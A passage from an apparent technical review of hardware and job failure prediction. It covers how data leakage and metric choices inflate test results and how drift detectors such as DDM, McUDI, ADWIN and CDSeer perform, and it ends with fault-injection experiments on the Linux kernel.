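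StreamDFP adds new data every day. When a disk fails, the system labels that disk's previous 20 days of data as failing, so the model can learn the early signs. Each decision tree has its own drift detector, and the system adapts or replaces a tree whose errors increase. Training and prediction for 37,000 disks took 13.5 seconds a day on an ordinary desktop processor.

The researchers compared learning algorithms with and without this drift response. Both versions learned from new data every day, so the comparison measures only the benefit of discarding outdated knowledge. The researchers limited false alarms to 1% of healthy disks for Backblaze and 0.3% for Alibaba. With one tree ensemble on the Alibaba data, the drift response raised precision from 17% to 76%. It also raised recall from 57% to 76%, which reduced the share of missed failures from 43% to 24%. The average warning came 11.6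 days before failure instead of 7.7.

On some Backblaze disks, however, recall fell. For a 4 TB Seagate model with false alarms limited to 0.5%, the drift response raised precision by at least 64 percentage points but lowered recall by 10.5 points. With a 2% limit, recall rose by 6.3 points. At the 0.5% limit, an operator who looked only at precision or F1 would have seen a large improvement even though the predictor was missing more failures.

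### What these replays leave out

Lyu and colleagues' main results and both later studies of the same records use AUC, which does not measure how many failures an operator would miss. For example, two hypothetical models could both have an AUC of 0.75. The first scores half of all failures above every healthy disk and the other half at random. The second spreads the failures evenly across the top half of the healthy disks' scores. If the operator can accept false alarms on 0.1% of healthy disks, the first model catches half of the failures and the second catches 0.2%.

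AUC also doesn't depend on the failure rate. With a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision would be about 20% on a day when 0.5% of Google's jobs fail and 61% on a day when 3% fail, though AUC could be the same on both days.

A model can also rank disks well and still predict the wrong number of failures. Amer and Long trained models on Backblaze records up to a given date and tested them on later failures, using test years from 2018 to 2026. Their boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.83 for failures within 90 days and 0.74 for failures within a year, but predicted about 22% and 19% too many failures, respectively. Amer and Long had used these test years while developing their models, so results on new data could be worse.

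Lyu and colleagues and *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* count a disk as failed when its sector-error count rises, whether or not it has stopped working. Many disks keep running long after that, and others fail without any sector errors. The two studies also kept only disks that were running throughout each one-week window, so a disk that died suddenly that week would drop out of the data. The Backblaze results therefore show how well models predict sector errors, and recall for real failures could be quite different.

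The job results have a similar gap. They exclude jobs shorter than five minutes, many of which had failed or been stopped right after submission. The researchers argue that such jobs waste few resources, but the predictor still cannot catch these failures.

The records are also old. The Google data come from 2011, and the newest of the three records covers two months of 2020. They show that models can become outdated within days or months, but not how quickly this would happen to a predictor for current GPU servers.

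Labels arrive unusually fast in these replays. A job's outcome is known when the job ends, and a rise in sector errors appears in the telemetry itself. The periodic and drift-guided strategies assume that all labels from one period are available before the next begins, but even with sector errors, an operator would wait another week for the outcomes of a month's last predictions. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues note that in some systems engineers have to investigate the cause of each failure before labeling it, which takes much longer. Monthly retraining in those systems would have to use older data.

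An alert raised during a replay cannot change whether a disk fails, because the outcome is already recorded. In a live fleet, operators act on alerts, and their actions change the records used to train the next model.

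## How test design can overstate performance

Random forests reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 in the time-ordered replays of Backblaze's disk records. Two years before that study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, predicted the same event, a rise in a disk's sector-error count, using only the records from 2015. Dividing the data at random into training and test sets gave an average AUC of 0.99, while training on the earlier records and testing on the later ones gave 0.91. The disks and the task were the same, so the difference came from how the data were split.

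The cause is leakage, which means that the training data contain information a live predictor would not have when it makes its prediction.

### What leaks in a random split

If a disk sends readings once a day and a predictor looks back seven days, each data window shares six days with the window before it. If a random split then sends 80% of all windows to training, a test window has at least one of its two neighbours in the training set 96% of the time. Neighbouring windows usually have the same label, so the model can get the test window right by memorising that disk's readings, which does not help it predict failures that have yet to happen.

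*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of bearing-fault models. It also shows that a bad split can make a model look worse. When the researchers shuffled individual readings before building the windows, accuracy fell to 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because each window mixed readings from unrelated moments.

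A random split also gives the model examples from the future. If a faulty batch of disks starts failing in June, some of the June failures land in the training set and help the model recognise the others. A predictor running live at the end of May would have had no such examples. Lu and colleagues' random split may have inflated their recall of 0.95 in both ways.

Engineers can also cause leakage before the split. If they copy the rare failures to balance the classes and then divide the data, copies of the same failure can end up in both the training and test sets. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) reviews many kinds of leakage and cites a survey that counted more than 290 affected papers in 17 fields. Some kinds do little harm. For leakage through principal component analysis, a method that condenses many inputs into a few, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026)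 reports a standardised effect of 0.08 in a study of 2,047 datasets, where even 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

### Re-tests in time order

In a 2021 study, Lyu and colleagues rebuilt job and disk predictors from three earlier papers, all of which had used random splits. For comparison, they picked thousands of test cases and trained a new model for each one on everything that had finished before it. No live predictor could have more data than that, yet the random splits generally gave higher scores.

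The random split also understated the share of failures missed. On the Google job records, a random forest missed 26% of failing jobs with a random split and 45% with a time-ordered one, based on the shares that Lyu and colleagues published. Precision was 54% with the random split and 48% with the time-ordered one.

To see whether random or time-ordered splits gave better estimates of later performance, the researchers set aside the second half of each record and split only the first half. With a random split, a tuned random forest for Backblaze disks scored an AUC of 0.986 in the test but 0.923 on the later half. With a time-ordered split, it scored 0.934 in the test and 0.927 on the later half. Random splits overrated single decision trees the most, so such splits can also distort comparisons between models.

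Microsoft researchers Xu, Sui and colleagues had raised the problem earlier, in *Improving Service Availability of Cloud Systems by Predicting Disk Error* (2018). They compared cross-validation, in which random portions of the data take turns as the test set, with online prediction, in which the model trains only on past data. They removed features that did not stay predictive over time. A counter that only rises could be such a feature, because its value partly reveals when it was read.

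Newer evidence comes from a related task. Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, predicted how long jobs on a French computing grid would run, using only what was known at submission. With random splits, the best model was a nearest-neighbour model, which explained 70% of the variation in runtime. This kind of model looks up the most similar training jobs, so it benefits greatly from near-duplicates. When tested on the latest 20% of jobs, the best model was a tuned boosted-tree model, which explained 24% of it.

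Leakage explains only part of this drop. Shafin and Ahmed also tried a running average of each user's earlier runtimes, which never uses later jobs. It explained 64% of the variation in a random split, but on the latest jobs it did worse than always predicting the mean. The averages stopped updating at the split date, so they were out of date for most of these jobs. A single cut-off date can therefore understate the performance of a predictor that updates every day. Replaying the jobs in time order with regular updates avoids both leakage and outdated averages.

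Amer and Long ran a stricter test that used actual disk failures and included every drive in service. The 10% of drives that their boosted-tree model scored highest accounted for 64% of the failures in the next 90 days. An operator who flagged all of those drives would catch about one failure for every 51 drives flagged. The model's AUC of 0.83 is well below the 0.99 from the random split, but the two studies also differ in the events and time periods covered by their predictions, so the split explains only part of the gap.

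### Test sets with too few healthy machines

Engineers can discard healthy examples from training data if they correct the scores afterwards, but discarding them from a test set raises the measured precision. The table shows the size of this increase for the earlier hypothetical fleet, whose predictor has a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Healthy cases per failure in the test set | Precision | F1 |
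|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 83% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.09 |

If researchers know how many healthy machines they discarded, they can correct the precision, but the result may be very uncertain. Suppose a test set keeps all 100 failures and a random 1,000 of 100,000 healthy machines, so each false alarm in the test set represents 100 among all the healthy machines. Suppose also that a predictor catches 50 of the failures and raises an average of one false alarm per test set of this kind. With one false alarm, its corrected precision is 33%. By chance, it will raise none 37% of the time, which gives a corrected precision of 100%. With two false alarms, the corrected precision is 20%.

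Some tests contain no healthy machines. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) estimates how many days a Backblaze drive has left, using only 2,444 drives that failed. The researchers kept all of a drive's records on the same side of the split, so near-duplicates didn't appear in both the training and test data. But because every drive failed, the test measures only how well the model predicts when a drive will fail, not how many healthy drives it would flag.

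### High scores with few failures caught

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues chose AUC to evaluate their disk and job failure predictors because failures are rare. This avoids the problem in the table above, but a predictor with an AUC close to 1 can still miss failures.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 machines fail, and the failing machines' scores are spread evenly across the top 2% of the healthy machines' scores. The AUC is 0.99. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 0.1% of healthy machines, the predictor catches about five failures and misses 95. Its overall accuracy is still 99.8%. AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, nearly all of which would be far too high for this operator.

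Recall at a stated false-alarm rate is more informative. Another option is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the failure rate, here 0.001, so researchers should report that rate next to the result.

### Counting windows or counting failures

Many tests score each data window separately, but operators care about whole failures and whole alerts. In a hypothetical example, four disks fail, and a predictor scores each one daily with a ten-day horizon, so 40 windows are labelled "failing". Staff need three days to copy the data off a disk.

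Predictor A warns once about each of three failing disks, between four and nine days ahead. It also flags one healthy disk for 12 days in a row. Predictor B warns about one failing disk on all ten days, but it warns about the other three only on their last two days. It also flags four healthy disks for a day each.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing windows flagged | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
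| Healthy windows flagged | 12 | 4 |
| Precision by window | 20% | 80% |
| Failures with any warning | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Failures with a warning in time | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Flagged disks that staff could save | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

Predictor A saves three times as many disks as Predictor B with half as many interventions, even though B scores far better when results are counted by window. Event-level scoring shows A's advantage only if late warnings count as misses. ByteDance's precision of 0.8 is an event-level figure because it counts alerts.

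Event-level scoring has its own weakness, which is that a long horizon gives a predictor many chances to be right. If a predictor flags each disk at random on 10% of days, it will give at least one warning in 65% of ten-day horizons. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) deals with a similar problem through a correction that researchers already use for clustering:

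adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (perfect score − chance score)

If a real predictor flags disks equally often and warns of 80% of failures, its adjusted recall is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

### Point adjustment

Anomaly detectors look for unusual telemetry, often without learning from labeled failures. Researchers have commonly scored them with a rule called point adjustment. Before calculating precision and recall, they count every moment of a fault as detected if the detector flagged any moment of it.

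The reasoning behind the rule is sensible, because one alert is enough to send an engineer to the machine. But the rule counts one correctly flagged moment as hundreds, while each false alarm still counts as one. Suppose a fault lasts 500 minutes of a 10,000-minute record, and a detector flags 1% of all minutes at random. It would flag about five faulty minutes and 95 healthy ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
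|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 5% | 1% | 0.02 |
| After adjustment | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026; not the Lyu who led the 2021 study) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.89 for random scores on synthetic data. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that random scores could equal the best published detectors under the rule.

For a failure predictor, the rule would also hide how early a warning came. If the ten days before a disk fails are labeled as the fault, a warning in the final hour counts as detecting all ten days.

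Kim and colleagues proposed applying the adjustment only if the detector flags at least a set share of the fault. In Lyu's test, a minimum of 20% cut the random detector's F1 from about 0.90 to 0.28, and a minimum of 50% cut it to 0.18. But a minimum would penalise predictor A, whose single early warnings were useful. For cases where one warning is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score that combines recall on whole events with precision before adjustment. This score gives the random detector in the example an F1 of about 0.10.

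Choosing the best of several runs can also inflate results. Lyu tested random detectors on 250 data series, each with one rare anomaly, and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. Measured by AUC, a single random attempt reached that level on 4% of the series, while the best of 41 attempts reached it on 60%. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. Testing a failure predictor on data with few failures has the same weakness if researchers train a model many times and report only the best run.

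### A test protocol

A test that follows these steps should give a result closer to live performance:

1. **Put time in order.** Train on earlier data, test on later data, and repeat this for several periods. Amer and Long's boosted trees predicted 2.32 times the actual number of failures for 2018 but only 0.82 times for 2019, so either year alone would have been misleading.
2. **Leave a gap as long as the horizon.** With a 30-day horizon and a test that starts on 1 July, the last training prediction should be from 1 June, because its outcome is known only on 1 July. The last test prediction also needs 30 days of records after it. Lyu and colleagues dropped all Google jobs that started on the last day of the record, since those that ended before the cut-off were more likely to have failed.
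3. **Keep each device on one side.** *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) recommends this for bearings, and it works equally well for disks and servers. A live predictor does keep scoring devices it has trained on, so an operator may also want a separate, time-ordered result for those.
4. **Keep the natural failure rate.** Include every healthy device, or at least correct for those left out. State how the test treats devices that leave service without failing. In Amer and Long's yearly tests, 6.2% of drives did so within a year, and the researchers counted them as non-failures.
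5. **Score whole failures.** Count warnings that come too late as misses, and give the number of false alerts per machine per week.
6. **Report recall for each type of fault, with an interval.** Include failures that left no usable telemetry.
7. **Report every training run**, or the average and the spread.

Most small clusters have too few failures for all of this. If a cluster has had 40 failures and the latest ten form the test set, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Dividing those ten by fault type would leave very few failures of each type to measure.

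Cross-validation by device is a reasonable substitute for a test in time order. The researchers randomly divide the devices into groups, and each group serves once as the test set, so all 40 failures count and the margin of error for recall shrinks to about 15 percentage points. This keeps near-duplicate records from the same device out of both training and test sets at once, but the model still trains on some data from after the failures it is tested on, so measured recall may be too high. The test can still rule out a poor model, because one that misses most failures even with this advantage is unlikely to do better in live use. If the model passes, the operator can run it without acting on its alerts and test it again in time order once more failures have occurred.

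## Experiments on detecting drift without failure labels

A careful test shows how good a predictor is when it enters service. To detect when it later gets worse, operators can use a drift detector. Error-based detectors compare predictions with true outcomes, so they need labels. Input-based detectors compare new telemetry with the training telemetry, so they can run the same day. Because failure labels arrive late, several research groups have tested whether detectors can work with few or no labels.

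### Detectors that monitor errors

The best-known error-based detector is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), it was the first to have separate levels for a warning and for drift. It works as follows:

1. After each labelled prediction, calculate *p*, the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and its standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*), where *i* is the number of predictions.
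2. Record *p*min and *s*min, the values of *p* and *s* when their sum was lowest.
3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*min + 2*s*min, give a warning and start training a new model while the old one keeps working.
4. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*min + 3*s*min, signal drift and switch to the new model.

If a model's lowest error rate was 10% after 10,000 predictions, *s*min is 0.3% and the drift level is 10.9%. This method works well when both outcomes are common, but not when failures are rare. The table shows the results for the earlier hypothetical fleet, where 100 of 100,000 machines fail each week.

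| Predictor | Misses | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally, recall 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 0.15% |
| Recall falls to 0.4 | 60 | 100 | 0.16% |
| All alerts stop | 100 | 0 | 0.10% |

In the worst case, when all alerts stop, the error rate falls by a third and DDM registers an improvement. A smaller decline, with recall falling to 0.4, is also hard to detect. If it happens after ten normal weeks, or a million predictions, the drift level is about 0.162%, and DDM's running error rate, *p*, rises slowly towards 0.160%. On average, *p* takes nearly ten more weeks to reach the warning level and never reaches the drift level.

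*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a successor called RDDM, which discards old results so that a long stable period has less influence. But using fewer results increases the standard deviation. With only one week of data, the drift level in this fleet would be about 0.187%, and the error rate would be even further from reaching it.

*Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) attributes the underlying problem to DDM adding false positives and false negatives together. A variant, DDM-OCI, applies the same test to recall on the rarer class, which would expose a predictor that had stopped raising alerts. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) tested DDM-OCI on synthetic data in which one case in ten belonged to the rare class, though failures in most fleets are much rarer than that. Some models had zero recall on the rare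 class, so the detector had no decline to find. Training on extra copies of the rare cases helped. However, the recall-based detectors also raised false alarms that reset the models several times, and in one set of tests the model with no drift detector performed best.

With a 30-day prediction horizon, late labels delay DDM by another month. Entering failures as soon as they happen would not solve this. DDM would count the misses weeks before the correct "healthy" predictions from the same days, so the error rate would look too high.

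### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Input-based detectors avoid the wait. Many of them use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*old(*x*) − *F*new(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of readings at or below *x*. Suppose five disks had temperatures of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 °C in the training data, and five disks now have 33, 37, 38, 40 and 42 °C.

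| Temperature | Old readings at or below it | New readings at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 34 °C | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 36 °C | 80% | 20% | **0.6** |
| 38 °C | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 40 °C | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at 36 °C. This is weak evidence because, with so few disks, two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least that much about 36% of the time.

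With large samples of *n* and *m* readings, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

*D* > 1.36 √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*))

The limit is 0.19 with 100 readings on each side, 0.019 with 10,000, and 0.0019 with a million. A large operator's test would therefore signal drift if the share of disks at or below 35 °C fell from 40.0% to 39.8%, which a slightly warmer week could cause. The temperatures would have changed, but a change that small is very unlikely to affect the predictions.

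False alarms are even more likely because the formula assumes independent readings, while a million daily readings might come from only 33,000 disks whose temperatures barely change during the month. Counting each disk as one reading raises the limit to about 0.011, more than five times the original. Testing a predictor's many inputs also produces more false alarms. If an operator tests 19 independent inputs separately at the 5% level, at least one will signal drift by chance 62% of the time.

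### McUDI: testing only the inputs that matter

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, tried to reduce these false alarms by ignoring inputs that have little effect on the model. Their detector has three steps:

1. Rank the inputs of a trained random forest by how much each one helps the trees separate failing cases from healthy ones, and keep those with above-average importance.
2. Calculate the distribution of the remaining inputs in the training data and in the new data.
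3. Compare the two with a KS test, and signal drift if the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The researchers tested the method on two of the public datasets used in the earlier replays, the 2011 Google job data and the 2015 Backblaze disk data. The disk data has about seven million samples. About seven of its 19 inputs were important to the model's predictions, as were nine of the 15 inputs in the job data. The researchers first divided the disk data into months, but the model's error rate changed in nearly every month, so they switched to weeks to get some periods without drift.

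They decided which periods had really drifted by training a model on one period and comparing its cross-validation error rate on that period with its error rate on the next. They counted a period as drifted if the two rates differed significantly in at least six of ten runs. The next table shows how often each method agreed with this classification. "KS test" means the same test on all inputs.

| Record | Method | Drift periods detected | Drift-free periods with no signal | Balanced accuracy |
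|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Always signal drift | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Disks | KS test | 72% | 9% | 0.41 |
| Disks | McUDI | 69% | 44% | 0.57 |
| Jobs | Always signal drift | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Jobs | KS test | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Jobs | McUDI | 82% | 1% | 0.42 |

(In the paper, "specificity" means the share of drift periods detected, although the word normally refers to correct silence.)

McUDI raised no alarm in far more of the drift-free weeks on the disk data than the plain KS test did, but it missed slightly more drift. It did worse on the job data than a rule that signals drift every day. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the method helps when the model relies on fewer than half of its inputs, because there are then more irrelevant changes to filter out.

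The classification may itself be wrong. If cross-validation put neighbouring readings from one disk into different folds, leakage would make the old error rate too low, and the following week would look like drift. Like DDM, the classification also uses the overall error rate, so a week in which the predictor missed more failures but raised fewer false alarms could count as free of drift.

McUDI reduced labelling only slightly because it triggered retraining in about 23 of 25 weeks on the disk data and 12.5 of 14 days on the job data. Compared with retraining every period, it cut the number of labelled samples by 6% for disks, from 4.01 million to 3.75 million, and by 9% for jobs, from 334,000 to 304,000. AUC was the same for disks, at 0.91, and 0.01 lower for jobs. A disk model that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.90, so an operator could have avoided all the new labelling and lost only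 0.01 in AUC.

Using the old model to choose which inputs to test also carries a risk. If a new type of failure shows up in a counter that the model barely uses, McUDI will not test that counter.

### How detectors compare

That study compared McUDI with only one other detector. *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft, compared five error-based and three input-based detectors on synthetic data, where the exact time of each change is known. ADWIN, an error-based method, performed best. It looks for a change in the average error within a window of recent results. With balanced classes, it detected every sudden change immediately and without false alarms. DDM missed the sudden change in all ten versions of each of the three datasets.

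ADWIN's advantage disappeared in harder conditions. When a change took 10,000 samples or more to complete, the error-based detectors raised many false alarms. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN detected the change late, after a delay of about 80% of the test's length. Nearly all the input-based detectors in that experiment missed a sudden change in 20% to 90% of runs. Classes in failure data are far more imbalanced than two to one.

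Results on real data were inconsistent. In Australian electricity price data, ADWIN identified the week in 1997 when the market rules changed and raised no false alarms, even though the classes were more imbalanced than in the synthetic data. In airline delay data, most detectors of both kinds signalled drift every day, including the two days before the change. Poenaru-Olaru concludes that the detectors are not fully reliable as alarms.

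The thesis also tested KS detectors on disk and job failures, using all inputs, the important inputs, or a condensed set from principal component analysis. None was best on all three records. Counting the changed inputs didn't help either, because some drift periods had fewer of them than drift-free periods. On the Alibaba jobs, the KS test on all inputs detected 66% of drift when it compared neighbouring weeks, but it never signalled drift in a simulation of live use. An operator therefore needs to test a detector the way it will be used.

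### Detectors that use a few labels

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a drift detector that needs expert labels for only some cases. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar ones, and an expert labels one case from each cluster. It then extends these labels to similar cases and uses the result to train a second model, the inspector. If the inspector's predictions start to differ more often from the main model's, CDSeer signals drift.

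One test used a month of router data from the telecoms company Ericsson and a model that predicts network congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades twice changed how packet delay and stability related to congestion, while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The table compares CDSeer with the Page–Hinkley test, an error-based detector that requires every label, and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its model's confidence is low. Precision and recall in the table are for detecting drift, not failures.

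| Data | Detector | Precision | Recall | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Ericsson routers | ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% |
| Ericsson routers | CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Google jobs | Page–Hinkley | 69% | 54% | 100% |
| Google jobs | ECHO | 1% | 75% | 92% |
| Google jobs | CDSeer | 18% | 36% | 0.8% |

The router result is impressive for so few labels, but it covers only two changes. Nobody knows when the Google data drifted, so Pham and colleagues ran the Page–Hinkley test on a model that was never retrained and treated the test's signals as the correct answers. The Google figures therefore measure agreement with another detector.

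It is also unclear whether CDSeer helped the router model predict congestion. Accuracy rose from 96.6% without a detector to 96.8% with CDSeer, but a model that never predicted congestion would have been correct about 96% of the time. The paper does not report recall for congestion.

Rare failures would be a harder test for CDSeer, which by default keeps only the latest 15 labels. If one case in a thousand is a failure, 15 randomly chosen cases would include a failure only 1.5% of the time. Clustering should raise that chance if failing machines look unusual, but it would not help when they look like healthy ones, and those are the failures a predictor is most likely to miss.

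### Related tests on server workloads

The Delft group has also tried input-based detection on models that predict or monitor server load. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) studied a model at the Dutch bank ING that forecasts processor and memory use two weeks ahead. Its detector, FEDD, summarises a stretch of data by eight properties, such as its variance and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. FEDD signals drift when the summary of the latest two weeks moves away from that of an eight-week reference period.

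Retraining when FEDD signaled drift, rather than on the bank's monthly schedule, reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67% over about nine months of data from eight machines. Forecast error was lower for seven of the 16 data series, higher for eight and unchanged for one. Most differences were small, but the error for memory use was 19% higher on one machine, whose load changed often and briefly. After each signal, FEDD has to collect data for a new reference period before it can signal again, and the researchers think it missed several changes during these pauses.

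Missing telemetry was also a problem because FEDD needs an unbroken series. The researchers closed each gap by joining the readings on either side. They warn that many gaps could distort the data enough to look like drift, so an operator would need to check for missing readings first.

In a similar experiment, retraining only when drift was detected gave lower recall than weekly retraining, a drawback that matters more for failure prediction. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, used FEDD to decide when to retrain a neural network that detects anomalies in Yahoo's internet traffic. When the network was trained on recent data only, precision was almost the same as with weekly retraining (0.45 compared with 0.46), but recall was 0.55 compared with 0.59. Without any retraining, recall was 0.49, so retraining on drift signals achieved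 only about 60% of the recall gain from weekly retraining.

### What no test on inputs can detect

Better statistics could fix some of these faults, but not all. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 memory modules, 1,000 show error pattern A and another 1,000 show error pattern B. The predictor has learned that pattern A is dangerous and flags every module that has it. A firmware update then changes how the servers correct errors, which makes A nearly harmless and B dangerous.

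| Error pattern | Modules | Flagged? | Monthly failures before update | Monthly failures after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Yes | 200 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 | No | 10 | 200 |
| Neither | 98,000 | No | 0 | 0 |

Recall falls from 95% to 5%, and precision from 20% to 1%. Yet each pattern appears in as many modules as before, so the input distribution is unchanged. There are still 1,000 alerts a month, and the total number of failures is still 210.

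An input-based test depends only on the inputs, so if their distribution has not changed, the test is no more likely to signal drift after the update than before it. A KS test at the 5% level would signal drift about 5% of the time in both cases, even with a larger sample. Monitoring the model's scores also fails, because the model calculates them from the same inputs.

This is concept drift without data drift, and the Ericsson upgrades show that it occurs in real equipment. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) states as a general rule that detecting real concept drift requires labels or a measure of the model's performance. Pham and colleagues point out that many label-free methods assume the inputs will change at the same time as their relation to the outcome, but nothing guarantees this.

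### Combining early signals with labels

However, the assumption is often reasonable. A new disk model or a different workload usually changes both the inputs and the risk of failure, and a broken counter changes the inputs immediately. A KS test takes little compute and can detect such changes weeks before the first labels arrive. An operator can then investigate the cause before deciding whether to retrain.

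The size of a change is a better trigger for investigation than its statistical significance. An operator can calculate *D* between pairs of past weeks in which the predictor worked well, and investigate only when a new value is clearly larger. If normal weeks differed by up to 0.03, a value of 0.002 needs no investigation, even if the number of readings makes it statistically significant. Comparing each hardware model and firmware version separately prevents a change in the mix of machines from being mistaken for a change in how the machines behave.

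Labels are still necessary for detecting changes like the one in the memory example, but labeling a random sample of machines is inefficient. In a fleet where 0.1% of machines fail each week, a random sample of 1,000 would include one failure on average, and often none. Checking every recent failure for an earlier valid alert works better. In the memory example, the predictor normally misses about one failure in 20, so three misses among ten failures would be suspicious. After the update, it would miss nine or ten of the next ten. With about seven failures a day, staff could discover the problem within two days.

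The operator should also have engineers diagnose a random sample of alerts, because acting on an alert may prevent the failure that would have confirmed it. In the memory example, about ten of 50 sampled alerts would be genuine before the update, and probably none or one afterwards. Detecting a smaller decline requires far more labelled failures, whatever the input test shows.

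## Experiments with injected faults and borrowed data

Some operators who have too few labelled failures cause more on purpose in a test system. Others use failure data from similar hardware, start from a model that someone else trained on unrelated data, or give the few failures they have more weight in training.

### Injecting faults into Linux

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults and recording what happens. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) separates software injection, such as intercepting a program's calls, from hardware injection, such as simulating a broken component.

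Dória and Campos used a public dataset of software faults, built by altering the binary code of the Linux kernel while a test program was running. The changes imitated programming errors such as bad pointers, failed memory allocations and missing instructions. Each run lasted ten minutes unless a failure ended it sooner. With a processor-heavy program, 42 of the 188 runs with an injected fault ended in failure. Another 43 runs had no injected fault and served as the healthy baseline.

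The detector works in three steps:

1. For each of five failure types, choose 8 to 15 of the 371 measurements. The best ones move away from their healthy values after the fault and also help a random forest recognise failing runs.
2. Every second, calculate how many standard deviations each chosen measurement is from its healthy average, and combine these into one weighted average per failure type.
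3. Take the highest of the five averages as the score, and raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for five seconds.

Dória and Campos then kept the chosen measurements and weights fixed and tested the detector on two other programs. They recalculated only the healthy averages and the threshold, using fault-free runs of each new program.

| Program | Failures detected | Median warning | Failure type correctly named |
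|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-heavy (training) | 40 of 42 | 82.5 s | 40 of 40 |
| Disk-heavy | 41 of 45 | 43 s | 14 of 41 |
| Memory-heavy | 47 of 50 | 83 s | 22 of 47 |

The detector caught failures almost as well on the new programs. But the false-alarm rate, about 0.9% on both, covers only fault-free runs. The 146 training runs in which a fault caused no failure are a harder test, because the detector may react to the fault itself rather than to an approaching failure. The paper doesn't report how many of these runs set off an alarm. If half did, precision on the injected runs would be about 35%.

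### What the explanations showed

The researchers also studied when and how each type of failure developed. They counted instability as starting when the number of abnormal measurements reached 35% of its peak for that run.

| Failure type | Runs | Median time from onset to failure |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 11 | 215 s |
| Crash | 6 | 97 s |
| Kernel | 6 | 51.5 s |
| Memory | 16 | 41 s |
| Hang | 3 | 38 s |

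An operator could not count on this much warning, since nobody knows a run's peak until the run ends. When Dória and Campos used instability to detect failures live, it gave 170 to 180 seconds' warning but caught only 27% to 32% of failures.

Some explanations would help an engineer tell known failures apart. Hangs and memory failures both look like a shortage of memory, but the kernel uses up the memory in hangs, while applications use it up in memory failures. Disk activity was a poor clue to the cause because, in CPU failures, crashes and hangs, it tended to be a reaction to earlier strain elsewhere in the system.

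Simple if-then rules did badly. The rules for memory failures had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.26, those for CPU, kernel and hang failures detected no failures, and the researchers found no stable rule for crashes. They also looked for the smallest change in the measurements that would make a model predict a healthy run. For kernel failures and hangs, two to six changes cut the predicted failure probability by more than 75%, but for crashes, five changes cut it by only 9.6%. Dória and Campos caution that changes that lower the predicted probability might not prevent the failure on a real server.

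Accuracy in naming the failure type was much lower on the new programs, at 34% and 47% of detected failures. Memory failures made up 38% of the training failures, so if the new programs had a similar mix of failures, always answering "memory" would have been about as accurate.

To test whether the signatures carried over between failure types, Dória and Campos trained a classifier on four of the five types at a time and used it to classify failures of the fifth. It was wrong in all 42 cases. The classifier apparently had no "unknown" option, since they leave the recognition of new types to future work, so it could not have scored above zero. The specific errors are more informative than the score. The classifier labelled 88% of memory failures as kernel failures and all three hangs as memory failures, which would have sent an engineer to the wrong part of the system.

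For missed failures, it matters more whether the detector would still raise an alarm for a type of failure absent from its training data. Dória and Campos think it might, because unfamiliar failures also disturb many measurements, but they report no detection rate for such failures.

### What injection provides and what it leaves out

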